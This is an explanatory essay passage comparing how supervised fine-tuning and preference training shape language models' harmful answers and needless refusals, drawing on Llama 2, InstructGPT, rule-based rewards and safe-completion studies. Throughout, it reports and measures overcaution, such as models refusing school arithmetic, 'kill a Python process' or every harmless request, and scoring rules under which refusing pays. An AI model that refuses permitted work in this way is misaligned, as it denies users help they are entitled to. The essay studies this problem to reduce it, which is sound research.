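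Better knowledge hasn't removed the problem. Live in the Future, a website that covers AI, reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis, which was the highest score at the time. It also reports a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten when the model went beyond what it knew. If that rate refers to the 43% of questions the model didn't get right, it answered somewhat under 40% of all the questions wrongly and abstained on about 5%. These figures don't show which stage of training was responsible, but they are roughly what we would expect from the scoring rule if the developers never penalized a wrong answer more than an abstention.

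## Harmful answers and needless refusals under the two kinds of training

A model may also decline a request because the answer could hurt someone. It can go wrong by giving a harmful answer or by refusing a harmless request, and it can easily avoid either error by always making the other, for example by refusing everything so that it never gives a harmful answer. Touvron and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they tested several chat models on about 2,000 prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers. The Falcon model broke the safety guidelines about as rarely as their own 34-billion-parameter model, but raters scored it much lower overall because its answers were only a sentence or two long and not very helpful. A low rate of harmful answers therefore means little unless the rate of needless refusals is also known.

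### When refusing pays

Suppose helping with a harmless request earns a model 1 point, helping with a harmful one costs it 9, and refusing earns nothing. If the request has a probability $p$ of being harmful, helping earns on average

$$(1-p) - 9p = 1 - 10p,$$

so refusing pays once $p$ passes 10%. The sum works like the one for guessing at an uncertain fact, except that the doubt is now about the request. If refusing a harmless request also costs half a point, a refusal earns $-0.5(1-p)$ on average, and the threshold rises to about 14%.

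More generally, let $g$ be the judge's margin for a helpful answer over a refusal when the request is harmless, and $h$ the margin for a refusal over a helpful answer when the request is harmful. Refusing pays when

$$p > \frac{g}{g+h}.$$

| Judge | $g$ | $h$ | Refusing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as in the example | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Also takes off 0.5 for refusing a harmless request | 1.5 | 9 | 14% |
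| Barely minds needless refusals | 0.1 | 9 | 1% |
| Barely minds harmful answers | 1 | 0.1 | 91% |

OpenAI's researchers have run into versions of both extremes, and in each case the model behaved roughly as the formula predicts.

Moving the refusal threshold reduces either harmful answers or needless refusals but increases the other. To reduce both, a model has to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

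### What a copied refusal teaches

SFT has no $g$ or $h$. The developer adds harmful requests to the training data, each with a refusal as its demonstration, and the model learns to copy the refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues, which found that making about 5% of the demonstrations refusals was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

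A refusal doesn't show which part of the request the contractor objected to. Suppose every demonstration prompt with the word "kill" is harmful and ends in a refusal. A model that refuses whenever it sees "kill" can reach the same SFT loss on these demonstrations as a model that understands the intent. Only the second model will answer "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about closing a computer program. That question comes from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary. OR-Bench also tests for needless refusals, on a larger scale.

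Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful request in a safety dataset to remove only the harmful part. They then fine-tuned an "uncensored" 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the original requests paired with refusals, and checked whether it would refuse the harmless rewrites.

| | Before SFT | SFT on refusals only | SFT on refusals and ordinary answers |
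|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewrites | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Loose paraphrases of the rewrites | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

In the last column, the model still refused most of the rewrites even though ordinary answers to harmless prompts had 80% of the weight in the loss. It refused fewer of the loose paraphrases, which had dropped many of the original details, so the refusals seem to depend on how closely a prompt resembles the training prompts. The team found the same pattern in the internal activity of a Llama 2 model, where the harmless questions it refused were closer to the rewrites than the ones it answered were.

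As a remedy, they then paired the rewrites with helpful answers and added these pairs to the demonstrations. The table compares this with adding general instructions from Alpaca, a standard dataset. SORRY-Bench contains harmful requests, and the other tests contain harmless ones.

| | Before SFT | With about 22,000 Alpaca examples | With 248 harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't refuse a harmful request (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
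| Refuses a hard OR-Bench prompt | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Refuses a school arithmetic problem | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refuses a database question | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |

A model that refuses 96% of school arithmetic has learned something very crude, and a commercial developer would presumably notice. The result probably isn't typical of larger pipelines. The scoring is crude too, since it looks for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and counts any other response to a harmful request as a failure. Still, 248 examples close to the harmful prompts did far more good than 22,000 unrelated ones. (The paper's text claims that this method takes refusals below the baseline, but for this model every refusal rate in its own table is above the rate before SFT.)

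So a model can learn more accurately from SFT which requests to refuse if somebody supplies harmless near-copies of the harmful ones. In reinforcement learning, the model can learn some of this from its own needless refusals, provided the judge scores them badly.

### InstructGPT: a reward with little penalty for harm

Because InstructGPT's contractors put helpfulness first when they compared answers, the margin $h$ was small. Ouyang and colleagues measured toxicity after each stage by giving the models the openings of 5,000 texts, ranging from mild to very toxic, and scoring the continuations with Perspective, an automatic toxicity rater. These are the average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, where lower is less toxic:

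| Instruction | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | InstructGPT (RLHF with pretraining updates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Be biased | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

With no instruction, RLHF undid the small improvement from SFT. InstructGPT and the SFT model were about equally toxic when instructed to be respectful. But when instructed to be biased, InstructGPT was much more toxic than either the SFT model or GPT-3, because RLHF had made it better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

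People who rated a sample of the continuations also found the SFT model the least toxic. But they liked its continuations least and thought they fit the preceding text worst. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that many were very short or degenerate, which is the same problem as with Falcon. The paper doesn't report refusal rates, so we can't tell how much of the SFT model's advantage came from saying less.

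### Putting harm into the reward

The obvious fix is to collect judgements about harm as well as helpfulness. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2022 for an assistant meant to be helpful and harmless, and Touvron and colleagues cite their work for the finding that the two aims are in tension.

Later that year, Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced much of the human labour with a model. The model criticises and revises its own answers, and the revisions become the demonstrations for SFT. A model then replaces the human raters who rank answers for reinforcement learning. Judgement therefore enters at both stages, even though SFT itself only trains the model to copy demonstrations.

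The judge in Constitutional AI works from written principles. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) object in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful. A second problem is that a refusal is almost never the more harmful response. If a judge applied that principle alone, $g$ would be close to zero or even negative, and the helpfulness comparisons would have to compensate.

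Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, keeps the two judgements apart. One model scores helpfulness, $r$, another scores harm, $c$, and training looks for the most helpful policy whose average harm stays below a limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - d\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the policy is over the harm limit and falls while it is under. Suppose any helpful answer scores 1 for helpfulness, and a harmful one also scores 1 for harm. At $\lambda=10$, helping with a harmful request earns $1-10=-9$, as in the first example. The developer chooses how much harm to allow, and the penalty is adjusted during training to meet that limit. The method sets no limit on needless refusals, which count only through the helpfulness they lose.

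### Llama 2's safety training

To make the Llama 2 chat models safer, Touvron and colleagues first had annotators write prompts that might draw out unsafe answers, together with safe responses, and added these to the SFT data. They stopped after a few thousand demonstrations because the model's safe responses were already more detailed than the average annotator's. They then used RLHF with a separate reward model for safety.

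The third step was context distillation. The team put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a prompt, recorded the answer, and fine-tuned the model to give that answer without the instruction. This caused more false refusals on harmless prompts, so the team used it only on adversarial ones. Even on those it could make a good answer vague, so the team had the model imitate the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

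On ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, the share of toxic outputs fell from 24.60% for the pretrained 70-billion-parameter model to 0.01% for the finished one. As with the model's TruthfulQA score, this comparison covers all the training after pretraining, so SFT alone might have produced most of the fall.

A comparison of two intermediate models comes closer to isolating the effect of preference training. Both had been through RLHF, but only one had been trained with adversarial prompts. That model got higher safety scores on the test prompts, with fewer very bad answers, and its helpfulness scores stayed about the same. These scores are weak evidence because they came from the team's own reward models.

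The team also varied the amount of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples, alongside 900,000 helpfulness examples. More safety data gave safer answers and more false refusals. With all the safety data, the model falsely refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 prompts the team had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Touvron and colleagues admit that their safety tuning "goes too far" in some instances.

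The paper says that each version of the model came from fine-tuning the pretrained model for two passes with the SFT procedure, although it also describes the safety data it varied as "used in the RLHF stage". The experiment therefore shows that safety data can cause needless refusals, but not which kind of training is more likely to cause them.

### Rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI ran the most useful comparison, because they measured both harmful answers and needless refusals after each stage of training. They wrote a policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. For each kind of request, the policy specifies whether the ideal response is a short refusal, a gentler refusal that acknowledges the user's distress, or a full answer.

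In the human version, annotators who knew the policy well produced four answers to each prompt, rated them from 1 to 7, and supplied an ideal answer. The ideal answers made up about 3% of the SFT data, and the ratings made up about 1% of the reward model's training data. The rest of the data at both stages concerned only helpfulness.

The rule-based version splits the policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as whether it apologises, whether it judges the user and whether it contains disallowed content. A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true. The reward is

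$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness alone. To set the weights $w_i$, the team had a model write good and bad answers to each safety prompt, ranked them by the policy, and minimised

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}}\big)$$

over the pairs. A pair adds nothing to this loss once the better answer leads by a full point. If it leads by only 0.3, the pair adds 0.7. There are about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a laptop a few minutes. People labelled only 518 answers, which the team used to refine the instructions for the grading model.

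The first model trained on the human ratings scored perfectly on safety but refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The team traced the refusals to the comparisons. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among the lower-rated answers, so the reward model's data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The reward model therefore scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, and $g$ was close to zero. The annotators had judged the answers correctly but had seen too few needless refusals to mark down. This imbalance, in 1% of the reward model's data, was enough to cause the refusals.

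Mu and colleagues repaired the data by replacing one of the worse answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal, then trained again. The table gives error rates for their largest models, which were about the size of GPT-4. Researchers who knew the policy did the human evaluation. The team took 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

| Reward | Unsafe, human evaluation | Needless refusals, human evaluation | Unsafe, WildChat | Needless refusals, XSTest |
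|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% | 0.5% |
| With human safety ratings | 0% | 15.3% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| With rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

Even with the repaired data, training on human ratings produced a model that was very safe but refused far too often. Using the rules instead made the model slightly less safe and removed most of the needless refusals.

The unsafe rates in the human evaluation look low partly because they are calculated over all 353 prompts, only 70 of which were harmful. If every unsafe answer came from those 70, the rates on harmful requests would be about five times as high. The WildChat rates don't have this problem, but they depend on the grader. Llama Guard, another automatic grader, rated 14.3% of the helpfulness-only model's answers unsafe, less than half the figure in the table, although it ranked the three models in the same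 order.

The best model depends on how often users ask for something harmful. The next table shows each model's score per 100 requests, calculated from the WildChat and XSTest error rates. As in the first example, a model gets 1 point for helping with a harmless request, −9 for an unsafe answer to a harmful one, and 0 for refusing.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Helpfulness only | Human safety ratings | Rules |
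|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.7 | 94.5 | 98.1 |
| 10% | 62.0 | 85.8 | 86.0 |
| 50% | −88.2 | 46.9 | 31.9 |

If one request in a hundred is harmful, the over-cautious model does slightly worse than the one with no safety data. If half are harmful, the over-cautious model is the best of the three. XSTest prompts are unusually confusing, so real users would probably meet fewer refusals than this comparison assumes. Mu and colleagues combine the two errors into a single F1 score. Because they chose to weight the errors equally, training with rules comes first at 97.1, helpfulness-only training second at 95.8 and training on human ratings last at 91.7.

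When the team tried grading models of four sizes, the policy's safety stayed about the same, but larger graders led to fewer needless refusals. With the smallest grader, the reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one 33% of the time on harmless requests and 5% of the time on requests that called for a short refusal. With the largest, both rates were below 2%. A proper refusal is easier to recognise than a properly helpful answer, so a weak grader is likely to push a model towards refusing.

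This comparison is somewhat unfair to human judgement, because the rules score every answer the policy writes during training, while human ratings affect the policy only through a reward model trained on a fixed set of them. The two can work together: in a smaller model, adding the rules to the reward model trained on human ratings cut needless refusals by 16 percentage points.

### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

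So far the model has had two options, but many requests allow something in between. Someone who asks how car thieves work could get an overview of common methods without instructions. Suppose such a partial answer earns 0.6 when the request is harmless and loses 1 when it is harmful. With the scoring from before, the best choice becomes:

| Chance that the request is harmful | Best response |
|---|---|
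| Below 4.8% | Full answer |
| 4.8% to 37.5% | Partial answer |
| Above 37.5% | Refusal |

The model now refuses far less often, and it also gives fewer full answers to doubtful requests.

OpenAI adopted a version of this idea for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that training a model to comply or refuse makes too much depend on what the user seems to intend. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, could treat two requests for the same information differently because of their wording, so reinforcement learning hadn't cured the problem that Xue and colleagues describe in SFT. The new reward looks at the answer. One model scores its safety, $s$, and another its helpfulness, $h$ (not the margin $h$ from before), each between 0 and 1, and the reward is

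$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A detailed answer with $h=1$ and $s=0.1$ gets 0.1, and a safe overview with $h=0.6$ and $s=1$ gets 0.6. A bare refusal with no value to the user gets 0, the same as the most dangerous answer. A refusal that gives a reason and suggests a safer alternative can still get more than 0, because the helpfulness score includes indirect help.

To test the method, the team trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one on refusals and one on safe completions. People then compared the two on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

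| | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Rated the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% |

The share of answers rated clearly unsafe also fell by a third. In a larger automatic evaluation, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, safe completions improved safety on requests that might have a harmful use and kept it about the same elsewhere. Safety dropped slightly on openly malicious requests, though the unsafe answers that remained tended to be less serious.

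Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than a point on a four-point scale. The scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark by definition, so a model trained to add advice to its refusals is bound to gain, which makes the increase less impressive. The paper also doesn't report how often either version refused harmless requests.

The difference was larger between production models. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 also differs from o3 in nearly every other way, including general ability.

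Neither comparison tests preference training against SFT. Both versions of the smaller model went through SFT and then reinforcement learning, and the new method changed both stages. In SFT, the model learned from demonstrations to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion and a refusal with alternatives. Those demonstrations could account for a good part of the improvement.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader move, through both SFT and RLHF, from plain refusals towards explanations and safe alternatives. Its own method adjusts the model's internal activity as the model writes, so that it still refuses, but more constructively. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning for safety training.

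### Results with an SFT control

Few of these experiments measured the model between SFT and preference training. Mu and colleagues did, on models that used about 0.5% as much computing power as their largest ones. SFT on the annotators' ideal answers and SFT on machine-written ones gave almost the same result, with both error rates around 10%.

Reinforcement learning with human ratings then nearly eliminated one model's unsafe answers but more than doubled its needless refusals. Reinforcement learning with the rules reduced both errors in the other model, which means it had become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than just more or less willing to refuse. When the team kept the machine-written demonstrations but rewarded only helpfulness, needless refusals fell by more than half and the unsafe rate hardly changed.

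Demonstrations still helped. When the team left out the safety demonstrations and relied on the rules alone, the model gave unsafe answers 4.2% of the time but refused 11.2% of harmless requests, compared with 6.3% when it had seen the demonstrations first.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the automatic evaluation uses the same yes-or-no statements as the rule-based reward, which biases it towards the rules, although the human evaluation of the large models found a difference in the same direction. Second, reinforcement learning changed both the training signal and the source of the training text. A version trained with offline DPO on the same ratings would have helped to separate their effects, but the team didn't include one.

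The table shows each error rate after SFT and after reinforcement learning. Two column headings in Mu and colleagues' table seem to be swapped for these models, so the figures here follow the reading that fits their text. The row for InstructGPT gives average toxicity scores when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, because Ouyang and colleagues didn't report a rate of unsafe answers.

| Study and training data | Harmful output | Needless refusals |
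|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues, no safety data | 28.9% → 15.1% | 2.7% → 4.4% |
| Same study, human demonstrations and ratings | 9.1% → 0.7% | 11.3% → 24.7% |
| Same study, human data cut to 518 answers | 24.4% → 5.1% | 3.3% → 28.5% |
| Same study, machine-written demonstrations, reward for helpfulness only | 10.3% → 10.8% | 10.0% → 4.4% |
| Same study, machine-written demonstrations, rule-based reward | 10.3% → 5.5% | 10.0% → 6.3% |
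| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | 0.199 → 0.196 | Not reported |
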